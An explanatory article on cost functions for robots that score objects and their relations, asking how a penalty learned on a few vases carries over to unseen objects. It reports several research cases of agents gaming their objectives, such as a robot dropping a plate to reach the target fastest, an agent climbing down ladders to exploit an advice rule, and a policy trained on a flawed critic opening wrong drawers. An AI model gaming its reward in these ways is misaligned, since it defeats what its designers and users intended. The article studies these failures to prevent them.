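# Object-centric and relational cost functions: extending a learned penalty to unseen objects of a known kind

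## What it means for a penalty to cover a new object

In robotics and in reinforcement learning (the training of an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward), a cost function assigns a penalty to an agent's actions or their effects, separately from the reward for its task. An object-centric cost function computes that penalty from a list of the objects in a scene and their properties, whereas other systems use the whole camera image. A relational cost function also uses the relations between objects, such as a cup being next to a laptop. Both appeal to designers, who can't train a robot on every breakable object it will encounter and want a penalty learned on a few objects to apply to others of the same kind.

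A household robot might be penalised during training for knocking over three blue glass vases, then encounter a red glass vase, a blue plastic vase and a clear wine glass in another home. The owner would want the penalty to cover the red vase in full, and the wine glass too, since it also shatters. Knocking over the plastic vase should carry little or no penalty because it can survive a fall. Such a robot is no longer hypothetical. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service.

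The owner's answers do not follow from the training. The three vases had colour, material and shape in common, and several rules fit the penalties perfectly:

| Rule that fits all three penalties | Red glass vase | Blue plastic vase | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise harm to blue objects | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Penalise harm to vases | covered | covered | not covered |
| Penalise harm to glass objects | covered | not covered | covered |
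| Penalise harm to blue glass vases | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Only the glass rule matches what the owner wants, and nothing in the three incidents favours it over the others. A robot that follows the colour rule will break the red vase and the wine glass while avoiding a piece of plastic. Even "glass" is a stand-in for "breakable", because a porcelain bowl breaks too.

### Side effects

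The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists practical research problems about AI accidents. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The objective puts no value on the vase, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify large damage elsewhere. Such damage is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and that someone minds. The definition requires that someone minds because, as Amodei and colleagues remark, there is no need to avoid a change that everyone likes.

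A designer who anticipates that a robot might break a vase can penalise it for doing so. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a harder case, in which there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", meaning any disruption a robot might cause, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. No designer can foresee all such cases and write them into the model.

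An alternative to the list is to penalise any change, comparing the world with its starting state or with what would have happened had the robot stood still. This penalty depends heavily on how the system represents the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one. Amodei and colleagues also suggest learning the penalty over many tasks and keeping it separate from the task reward, because harms may be more alike across tasks than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. The red vase is a narrower test of whether a learned penalty transfers, since the task stays the same and only the object is new.

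### Two ways to use a cost

An agent can be trained to maximise *r* − *λc*, where *r* is the task reward, *c* the cost and *λ* a weight. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates damage during robot manipulation, includes a task in which a robot must place a plate on a counter. Trained on task reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that shortened the distance to the target fastest. It learned to put the plate down gently when a damage penalty was subtracted at a weight of 2. However, an agent trained this way can still do best by causing harm if the gain in task reward is large enough. At a weight of 2, a robot does best to break a vase of cost 10 whenever the shortcut adds more than 20 to its task reward.

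The alternative is a budget. The constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, keeps reward and cost apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

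Here π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action *a* in a state *s*. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, and *d* is the budget. The agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below *d*. The two uses are closely related, since many algorithms solve the constrained problem by adjusting *λ* during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget.

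Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for a budget rather than a fixed weight wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A fixed weight sets a trade-off between task and harm, and the designer learns only afterwards how much harm results. In one of their examples, which concerns the size of a neural network rather than damage, searching for the right weight took seven full training runs. They accept fixed weights for soft preferences. By that standard, a designer could use a weight for "slow down near ornaments" but should use a budget for "break nothing".

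Neither a weighted penalty nor a cost budget determines whether an unseen object is covered, because both methods take the cost function *c* as given. If *c* returns zero for the red vase, the penalty is zero at any weight, and the robot can smash the vase and stay within budget. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. Simulated benchmarks can hide this problem. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), for instance, the designers decided beforehand which objects are fragile "vases" that carry a cost, whereas a robot in a home has to work out which objects are fragile.

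### Instance, kind and harmful property

An instance is one particular object, such as the vase on this table. A kind is a class of objects that a system treats alike, such as vases. The harmful property is what makes the event damaging, in this case fragility. A programmer might write it as the predicate fragile(*x*), which is true of some objects and false of others.

A penalty can be tied to particular instances, to a kind of object, or to a property such as fragility. If it is tied to instances, it protects only the three training vases. Tying it to fragility does what the owner wants, but a camera does not record whether an object would break, and testing this could break the object. The robot can see shape, colour and sheen, and can often recognise a kind from these. It can therefore use the kind as a proxy for the property, since most vases are fragile. The proxy is only as good as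 the match between the two, so a penalty on vases would needlessly protect a plastic vase and would not cover a fragile wine glass.

The penalty can also depend on an object's surroundings. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) taught a simulated robot a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase on carpet, a mild side effect, and 10 for breaking one on a hard surface, a severe one. A classifier then used the features of each state to extend these labels to states the robot had received no feedback on. The penalty for breaking a new vase therefore depends on which features the classifier uses. If they included the floor but not the vase's material, a plastic vase and a glass one on the same floor would get the same penalty.

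Human feedback seldom distinguishes the levels. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the movement does not show which object on the table mattered, or whether its type or its state was the reason (a cup might matter only when full). Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested this with a cup beside the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. Every cost learned from corrections to the arm was tied to the place where the two objects had stood, even when the model received each object's type as an input, so a list of objects alone did not resolve the ambiguity. When a person instead moved the laptop away while the robot repeated the same motion, one of the models recovered something close to the true cost. The researchers generated the feedback themselves and have not yet studied how ordinary users would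 give it.

### Why a cost fitted to pixels can follow colour or background

A cost fitted to pixels is a neural network that maps a camera image to a penalty. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the penalties in the data, and it can use any pattern in the pixels that predicts them. The colour blue predicts them perfectly, and so does a white counter if all three vases stood on it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, explain that such shortcuts arise when the factors that matter and those that don't, such as background or viewpoint, vary together in the training data. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), which pattern the network learns depends partly on how easily it can extract that pattern. Colour is available directly in the pixel values, while shape has to be worked out from many pixels together.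 Early in training, networks also favour the features with the greatest variance, which *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) identifies as often being colour or background, and a vase fills little of a room. In one whole-image cost that Liu and Ding (2026) analysed in *DOCK*, the positions of the object contributed 2.80% of the total. More images of the same three vases would not help, because the intended rule and the shortcut agree on all of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network that should have told stars from moons by shape but used their location in the picture.

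Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the colour case directly by training an agent from pixels to find a yellow line in a maze. When the maze held a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version and traced the preference largely to the colour channel (the red, green or blue part of the image) through which an agent happened to detect the line. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, though their training differed only in the random seed. These agents learned a goal rather than a penalty, but their training likewise left open whether colour or shape mattered, so two robots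 that learn from the same three vases could end up with different costs.

The background can lead a robot to choose the wrong action. In one experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the training data associated a white background with pulling a book out sideways. When the background was white, the robot often pulled sideways even if a second book lay on top, and the second book fell.

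Ordinary test scores may not reveal any of this. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that did well on held-out test comparisons but still encouraged poor behaviour. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines Robometer, a model that scores a robot's camera images against an instruction. Robometer scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 at telling successes from cases where the robot opened the wrong drawer. Training a robot on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

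### Three conditions for the penalty to carry over

Computing the cost from a list of objects can exclude the background. Colour still affects the cost if the list records it, since colour is a property of the object as well as of the image. For the penalty to cover a new object, the robot's perception must distinguish the object from the rest of the scene, the system must group it with the objects involved in earlier penalties, and the event must harm it in the same way.

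Each of these can fail while the others hold. A red vase in front of a red curtain may merge with the curtain, whether the system represents objects by masks (sets of pixels) or by slots (a fixed number of object vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for objects). The system's list of objects then has no entry for the vase, so no penalty applies to it, however well the system learned the cost. In a plainer room, the robot may separate the vase but group it with the red cushions because of its colour. With the plastic vase, the system detects the object and correctly classes it as a vase, but the penalty is wrong because this vase doesn't break. Better perception won't fix this unless the system also stops treating all vases alike. To cover the wine glass, the system needs to group objects by whether they break, not by whether people call them vases.

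Modest error rates add up across the three conditions. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the penalty carries over correctly about 73% of the time. Errors can also cancel out. A robot that fails to see the plastic vase gives it no penalty, which happens to be correct, so a designer cannot tell from the number of broken objects alone which part of the system works.

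## Computing and learning a cost object by object

Suppose the robot's perception has already turned a room into a list of object vectors. The simplest cost function over such a list scores each object separately and adds up the scores:

$$C = \sum_{i} g(z_i, z_i')$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of object *i* before the robot acts, and $z_i'$ is its vector afterwards. The function *g*, usually a small neural network, turns the two vectors into one number. That number should be high if a vase went from standing to shattered and zero if nothing happened to it. *g* uses the same weights for every object in the room.

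### Any number of objects, in any order

A network that took the whole list as one long input would need a fixed number of objects and would learn separate weights for each place in the list. If the vase came first throughout training but third in a new home, the weights trained on the vase would be applied to some other object. Five objects can be listed in 120 orders, and the training data would have to cover them. With a shared *g*, a sixth object adds a sixth term, and reordering the list leaves the total unchanged.

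*Deep Sets* (2017) turned this idea into a general design that applies one network φ to every element of a set, adds the results, and passes the total through a second network ρ. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the theorem behind this design. If the elements come from a countable set, every function that doesn't depend on their order has the form $\rho(\sum \phi(x))$. The additive cost is the special case in which φ is *g* and ρ returns the total unchanged.

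A sum of separate scores for each object can't represent a harm that depends on what happens to several objects together. For example, losing one of two spare keys is a nuisance, but losing both locks the owner out. If a harm depends on the relation between two objects, the cost function needs extra terms for pairs of objects. A sum does let the designer see how much each object contributed to a penalty, which helps when the penalty looks wrong.

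### Why transfer depends on the representation

Sharing *g* ensures that a red vase gets some cost, but it might be the wrong one. To see how wrong, join an object's two vectors into one longer vector $x = (z, z')$, and suppose that *g* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between its inputs. Then

$$|g(x_{\text{new}}) - g(x_{\text{known}})| \le L\,\lVert x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{known}}\rVert$$

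If the known vase has a cost of 10, *L* is 10 and the new object lies 0.1 away, the new object's cost must fall between 9 and 11. The inequality compares the two objects only by the distance between the vectors the encoder produces for them, so it doesn't directly take into account whether either is a vase or made of glass.

In a made-up example, a vector has three entries, each 1 or 0, for whether an object is glass, blue and fallen. The blue glass vase goes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) when it falls, and training sets the cost of that fall at 10. The same vase left standing costs 0. These two events are one unit apart, so a function that fits both must change by 10 over one unit, and *L* must be at least 10. The example assumes that *L* is exactly 10 and that costs are never negative.

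The red glass vase goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1). It differs from the blue one in the colour entry, both before and after, which puts it √2 or about 1.41 away. The blue plastic vase differs in the material entry and is also 1.41 away, so the bound cannot tell the vase that the owner wants to protect from the one that can survive a fall. An encoder that shrinks one of the entries changes this:

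| Representation | Red glass vase: distance and possible cost | Blue plastic vase: distance and possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| All entries at full size | 1.41; 0 to 24.1 | 1.41; 0 to 24.1 |
| Colour shrunk tenfold | 0.14; 8.6 to 11.4 | 1.41; 0 to 24.1 |
| Material shrunk tenfold | 1.41; 0 to 24.1 | 0.14; 8.6 to 11.4 |

Shrinking colour gives the owner what she wants, because it forces a nearly full penalty on the red vase and allows a penalty of zero on the plastic one. A clear wine glass gets exactly the same penalty as the red vase, since these vectors have no entry for shape. Shrinking material does the reverse and forces a penalty of at least 8.6 on the plastic vase. A steeper *g* could still separate the plastic vase from the glass one, but it would need an *L* of about 71, which would make the bound useless to the designer for the red vase.

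So far the bound limits only how much the learned cost can vary. For the learned cost to be correct on the new object, the true cost must also be similar for the two objects. Let ε be the error on the known object and *L\** the steepness of the true cost over the same vectors. The error on the new object is then at most

$$\varepsilon + (L + L^*)\,\lVert x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{known}}\rVert$$

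Better training can reduce ε, and a designer can limit *L*, but *L\** depends on the encoder and on what breaks. If the encoder gives a glass vase and a plastic vase nearly the same vector, *L\** is very large and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### Sum or maximum

A designer could also count only the cost of the worst-affected object, $C = \max_i g(z_i, z_i')$. This also works for any number of objects in any order, but it ranks some outcomes differently than the sum does. Suppose one route breaks a vase, at a cost of 10, and another nudges thirty cushions, at a cost of 0.5 each. A robot that minimizes the sum breaks the vase, because the cushions total 15, while a robot that minimizes the maximum nudges the cushions, because that route then costs only 0.5.

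With a maximum, three broken vases cost the same as one, so a robot that can't avoid breaking the first has no incentive to protect the others. But a sum accumulates small errors. If *g* wrongly assigns a cost of 0.3 to each of forty untouched objects, the sum includes 12 points of false cost, more than the cost of a broken vase, while the maximum includes only 0.3. A budget on the sum limits total damage, while a budget on the maximum limits the damage to any one object.

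Ngui and colleagues used a smooth version of the maximum in their model of a robot arm near a laptop. A shared network scores each object, and the model combines the scores as $\tau \log \sum_i \exp(g_i/\tau)$, with τ set to 0.5. Two objects that score 10 each give 10.35, whereas a sum would give 20. The result still rises slowly with the number of objects, and forty objects that all score zero give 1.84 before the model's final rescaling. Every object keeps some influence on the result, which matters when the cost has to be learned.

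### Learning from feedback on a whole scene

People rarely score objects one at a time. It is easier to show someone two recordings of a robot and ask which is better. The standard comparison model, named after Bradley and Terry, links such a choice to the costs of the two outcomes A and B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(C(B) - C(A)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(B) - C(A))}}$$

Equal costs give a probability of 0.5, and if C(B) is 2 higher than C(A), the probability of choosing A is 0.88. Training minimises −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the choice a person made. When someone prefers A, each update raises C(B) in proportion to 1 − *P*, so a choice that already had a high probability changes the costs little.

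For example, in outcome A the robot goes around a rug with a vase on it. In outcome B it catches the rug, which slides, and the vase falls and breaks. The owner prefers A. For simplicity, the model stores one cost for "vase breaks" and one for "rug slides", both starting at zero. An unchanged object always costs zero, and the step size is 1. At first both outcomes cost zero, so *P* is 0.5 and the update is 0.5. Since C(B) is the sum of the two stored costs, both rise by 0.5. The model now gives the owner's choice a probability of 0.73. A second pass adds 0.27 to each cost and raises the probability to 0.82.

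The model's predictions keep improving, but it now penalizes sliding a rug as much as breaking a vase. Repeating the same comparison will never separate the two penalties, because they change together every time.

A neural network has no separate store for rugs and vases. The update changes the shared weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(\text{vase}) + \nabla_\theta\, g(\text{rug})\big]$$

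where η is the step size. Raising the cost of this vase tends to raise the cost of other objects with similar vectors, including a red vase in another home, and that is the transfer the designer wanted. The same update tends to raise the cost of sliding any rug anywhere. Shared weights spread mistaken blame just as efficiently as correct blame.

Under a maximum, only the highest-scoring object receives the update. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) describes this defect in sound detection, where a network must locate a sound given only a label for the whole recording. Only one moment of the recording gets an error signal, so the network may miss other occurrences of the sound. In the living room, if the rug's starting score is slightly higher than the vase's, the rug gets the whole penalty and the vase's score stays near zero. The smooth maximum divides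 the update among the objects in proportion to exp(*g*/τ).

Fitting the whole scene correctly doesn't show that *g* assigns the right costs to individual objects. The same problem arises in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains models to score each step in a chain of reasoning from a label on the whole chain. Such a model could label every chain correctly by using only the final step, and its scores for earlier steps might then mean nothing. High accuracy on held-out comparisons likewise doesn't rule out that *g* assigns far too high a cost to a rug.

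A single comparison in which the rug and the vase change separately fixes the problem, but someone has to know to ask for it. Suppose the owner sees a bare rug slide in one recording and a vase break on a bare floor in the other, and prefers the first. After one update from the original comparison, both events have a cost of 0.5, so the model gives her choice a probability of 0.5. The new update adds 0.5 to the vase's cost and subtracts 0.5 from the rug's, leaving them at 1 and 0.

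Even then, the comparisons don't determine how large the vase's cost should be. If the owner never chooses a broken vase, the loss keeps falling as that cost grows, so the size of the learned cost depends on when training stops. A designer who wants to set a budget in units of broken vases needs another way to fix the scale.

### Feedback that names the object

If the owner points at the vase, the system can train *g* on each object separately, with a target of 10 for the vase and 0 for the rug. A simulator can supply such labels without a person, as *OopsieVerse* does by tracking the condition of a plate. Moving the laptop, as in the experiments by Ngui and colleagues, also identifies the object without words. The robot's motion hasn't changed, so the motion can't explain why the person now accepts it.

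A verbal answer can also create the missing comparison. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had decided it. The method treats every feature the person leaves out as irrelevant. It makes new training examples by swapping those features' values between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice. In the living room example, the answer "because the vase broke" would produce a comparison between a sliding rug with an intact vase and a still rug with a broken vase. This is nearly the comparison that separated the two costs above. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase the effort of answering.

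The method treats anything the owner doesn't mention as something the owner doesn't mind, which is risky. An owner who mentions only the vase may also mind that the rug tore, and the swapped examples would teach the robot that torn rugs carry no penalty.

Naming the vase also leaves open whether its colour, shape or material mattered, so the owner has to give a reason. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how much reasons help. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each of four tasks the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The researchers then swapped the colours. An image-based model trained only on comparisons identified the better recording 53% of the time on the picking task and 59% on the pulling task. When the training also included the reason that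 the cube is larger, the figures were 96% and 98%.

Their method converts the reason into a direction in the space of vectors that describe recordings. It trains the model to explain each choice by the component along that direction, while holding the rest of the reward equal between the two recordings. Because each vector describes a whole recording, the experiment tests how useful reasons are but doesn't test the additive cost.

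In a version where the model received the positions of the cubes instead of images, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task only marginally improved the models without this method. With reasons on just a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking after the swap reached 78%, against 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. However, a program wrote the reasons, and real users might give vaguer or less reliable ones.

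### Choosing what to ask about side effects

Some questions take more effort to answer than others, and Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what form. Their system has seven kinds of feedback. A person can approve or reject proposed actions, or correct the robot as it moves. Each of these also has a fuller version in which the person grades the harm as mild or severe. The robot can ask which of two actions is safer, or ask for a demonstration to compare with its own plan. It can also track the person's gaze and compare that with the outcomes of its actions.

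The robot first groups situations with similar features. It asks more questions in the groups where the latest answers contradicted its predictions. To choose a form of question, it considers how informative that form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. It also still tries forms it has seldom used.

Some of these formats introduce errors. A plain rejection doesn't include a severity grade, so the robot records the harm as severe and gives a vase broken on carpet a penalty of 10 instead of 5. If both actions in a ranking question are safe, the choice between them is random, but the robot marks the action that wasn't chosen as unacceptable and penalizes it, much as it did the rug.

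The classifier that extends the answers to new situations uses features the designers supplied. In the vase task, these are whether a vase is present and whether the floor is carpeted. In a city navigation task, they are the type of surface and whether there is a puddle. A vase the robot has never encountered gets the full penalty, but only because something outside the learning system has already marked it as a vase. The robot learns which combinations of the given features are harmful, but it still needs a way to obtain those features for a new object.

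Across four simulated tasks, the resulting side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those from other ways of choosing questions. Avoiding harm made the tasks take longer. In city navigation, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties. In box pushing, the figures were 46.2, 39.8 and 44.6. Corrections alone reduced side effects with less feedback than other single formats, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. The researchers assumed accurate answers and simulated them in three of the tasks. The fourth, an Atari game, used recorded human play and gaze.

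### From four bottles to forty

*Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) applies a per-object function to a robot arm that has to reach through a cluster of bottles. The arm may touch and push them, but tilting any bottle by more than 15 degrees counts as a failure.

One network takes the arm's next position and the recent movements of one bottle, both measured relative to that bottle. It returns a number that is zero or higher if the bottle is expected to stay safe. The robot runs the network once for every bottle and keeps the lowest result, which belongs to the bottle in most danger. Because the network measures safety and *g* measures harm, taking this minimum corresponds to taking the maximum of a cost. If the lowest result is negative, the robot samples movements close to the planned one and takes the closest whose lowest result is zero or higher.

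The researchers trained the network on scenes with only four bottles. Their 1,200 runs gave 9.6 million pairs of successive states. The simulator labelled each pair as safe or unsafe for one particular bottle, so a bottle was not marked unsafe because of what happened to its neighbours. The first version of the network was so cautious that the arm froze in crowded scenes. The researchers then collected 47 more batches of data, mostly of contacts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and retrained the network.

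They tested it on 4, 10, 20 and 40 bottles, with 100 runs at each number. It reached the target safely more often than the simpler methods, and its advantage was clearest in the crowded scenes. With the larger of two safety margins, no bottle passed the limit in the scenes with 4 and 10 bottles. Some did with 20 and 40, but only slightly, and the maximum tilt in the failed runs averaged 17.65 and 18.88 degrees. For an arm that moved straight towards the target, those averages were 68.16 and 46.40 degrees.

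Scoring bottles one at a time works even though bottles push each other over, apparently because the network receives the history of each bottle's movement. If a bottle drifts left when the arm pushes it forward, something else is probably leaning on it, and the network can detect this without a model of the other bottles. The history can also reveal weight and friction, which the researchers varied from bottle to bottle and did not give to the network.

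The paper includes a bound similar to the distance bound. If the robot's prediction of where a bottle will end up is wrong by at most ε, and the safety function changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, a safety margin of *L*ε is enough. Better predictions therefore allow a smaller margin. In the experiments, the smaller of the two margins appeared to allow more violations.

Every bottle had the same height and radius, and the simulator gave the network exact positions and tilts. The experiment is good evidence that a per-object function can handle more objects, new arrangements and hidden differences in weight, but it provides no evidence about a wine glass, which would tip differently because of its shape, or about vectors estimated from camera images.

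### Harms that belong to no single object

A list of objects represents spills badly. When sweets pour out of an open bag, the owner minds even though the bag and every sweet are intact. To capture this, the list would need an entry for each sweet or an extra entry for "spilled". *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead computes safety from a latent code, a set of numbers that a neural network extracts from the whole scene.

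Their system has three learned parts. A world model turns camera images into a code *z* and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier ℓ(*z*), trained on images that people or a simulator labelled, is negative when a failure is visible. A value function *V* then looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

where *z'* is the predicted code after action *a*. *V* is negative if a failure has already happened or if every available action leads to one. A filter checks each planned action and switches to the safest known action when the predicted value falls too low. In one simulated sequence the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. *V* was already negative at step 14, when they began to wobble.

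This early warning is an advantage over a cost that appears only after the damage. But it comes from looking ahead, which doesn't require a code of the whole scene. Jin and colleagues also train their per-bottle function to predict trouble.

In a simulation where a car had to avoid an obstacle, the filter used images to tell safe states from unsafe ones with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.987 for a version given the true position. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a red block toppled from 36% to 20%, and all the remaining runs succeeded. At its strictest setting, a rival filter based on estimated risk let blocks topple in 22% of runs, but it left the task unfinished in 70%.

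A test on a real arm used a bag of Skittles and a deliberately poor control policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and in 26.4% with it. In three of the four spills with the filter, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a good policy.

After training only on a red bag, the filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and from a red bag on a black tablecloth. A learned cost can therefore avoid depending on colour or background even without an object list. The researchers suggest that their image encoder, pretrained on a large collection of images, treated the bags as equivalent. But the filter failed to prevent spills from two varieties of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. They think this was because the world model's training data didn't show how such bags move. Each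 test replayed a single recorded unsafe movement, so the results are weaker evidence than a full set of trials would be.

A designer who gives up the list also loses the shared *g*. The design then doesn't ensure that a harm learned with one vase in the room will count when there are three, and the output doesn't show which object caused an alarm. The world model also needs examples of the harm. For the Skittles task, these included 150 demonstrations in which the operator spilled the sweets.

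Each new constraint also requires a new value function, though later work reduces this need. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter that can be given a picture of the outcome to avoid while the robot is running. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts the constraint in words. Its filters reduced collisions, although the vision-language versions still had high collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task.

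A more basic problem is that the code may not contain the object. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a maze. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter on the world model's ordinary code classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The block was in the camera image, but the encoder, which had learned to predict the next code, discarded it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter could distinguish to only 10%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reached 86% with a code of 20 numbers.

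The problem would not show up in an overall error rate. Mootz and colleagues set each filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions, and each did. Yet the filter on the ordinary code accepted 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused and refused 30.2% of safe actions, compared with 2.9% and 16.1% for the filter on the separate encoder. These figures come from one maze and one world model.

Scene codes and object vectors can't include properties that the sensors don't measure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to lift a pan before it overheated. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. A filter that had also learned from infrared images lifted it every time. Object vectors computed from the colour camera alone would not reliably encode temperature either, so *g* would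 give a hot pan and a cold one the same cost.

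## Penalties written as relations between objects

A cup of water is harmless on a bare table, but a robot that carries it over a laptop puts the laptop at risk. A cost that scores each object separately can penalize the damage once the laptop is wet. The owner wants a penalty earlier, while the cup is still upright, and that requires a cost term that depends on both objects.

To see why, suppose the cup can be over the left or the right end of a desk, and the laptop can lie at either end. The penalty should be 5 when the cup is above the laptop and 0 when they are at opposite ends. If the cost is one score for the cup plus one for the laptop, then

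$$C(\text{left},\text{left}) + C(\text{right},\text{right}) = C(\text{left},\text{right}) + C(\text{right},\text{left})$$

because both sides add up the same four scores. The left side should be 10 and the right side 0, so no choice of scores works.

### One rule and its groundings

A designer can write the missing term with predicates:

$$\text{liquid}(x) \wedge \text{electronic}(y) \wedge \text{above}(x,y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{cost } 5$$

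Here ∧ means "and", and liquid(*x*) is true if *x* contains liquid. The rule is lifted, meaning that it uses variables instead of naming a particular cup and laptop. Replacing the variables with particular objects gives a grounding, such as "the blue cup contains liquid, the laptop is electronic, and the blue cup is above the laptop". In a robot, each predicate also needs a classifier that returns true or false for the objects that replace its variables, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*.

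Suppose a room contains two full cups and three devices. The five objects form 20 ordered pairs, but only six have a cup as *x* and a device as *y*, so six groundings can incur the penalty. The owner then buys a tablet, which the robot has never encountered. There are now 30 ordered pairs and eight groundings that can incur the penalty. In the two new groundings, the tablet is under one of the cups, and each carries the full penalty of 5 without further training.

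This works only if the robot's classifier for electronic(*y*) returns true for the tablet. If it misclassifies the tablet as a tray, both new groundings are false and the penalty is zero. A lifted rule applies to every object that satisfies its predicates, so whether it covers a new object depends on the classifiers.

The number of groundings also rises quickly with the number of variables. Twenty objects give 380 groundings of a rule with two variables and 6,840 of a rule with three.

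A robot can also make a lifted rule from a single incident. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes doing this for rules about actions by replacing each object with a fresh variable. But the robot must decide which facts about the incident to keep. If a red mug of tea was above a silver laptop and the robot keeps the colours, the rule covers only red containers and silver devices. If the robot keeps only above(*x*, *y*), the rule penalises holding anything over anything. In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) make a similar point about folding clothes. A preference for "symmetric" applies to more garments than one for "the left and right sleeves are symmetric".

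*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert choose which facts the advice depends on. In a simplified version of the Atari game Seaquest, the system described one difficult moment with eight facts about divers, positions and oxygen. The expert advised the agent to move up and named low oxygen as the only relevant fact, so the advice applied whenever oxygen was low. The agent could ask for advice only five times. Its learned behaviour matched 75% of the reference rules written by GPT-5, compared with 44% when the expert recommended actions without naming facts and 21% with no advice.

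A rule can also be too broad. In another game, the researchers gave the agent a rule in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down so it could climb up again.

### Scoring pairs with a neural network

The neural counterpart of the rule applies one shared function to every pair of related objects:

$$C = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} h(z_i, z_j, r_{ij})$$

*E* is the set of edges in a scene graph, which describes the scene with objects as nodes and relations as edges. The vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ describe the two objects joined by an edge, and $r_{ij}$ describes their relation, such as their relative position. The function *h* is a small network with the same weights for every edge. Edges have a direction because a cup above a laptop differs from a laptop above a cup.

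A new tablet adds edges to the graph without adding weights to the network. As with the per-object function *g*, the tablet's scores are reliable only if the pairs it forms with other objects resemble those in training. A programmer doesn't have to define "above", but nobody can tell which pairs the network will penalise by inspecting it.

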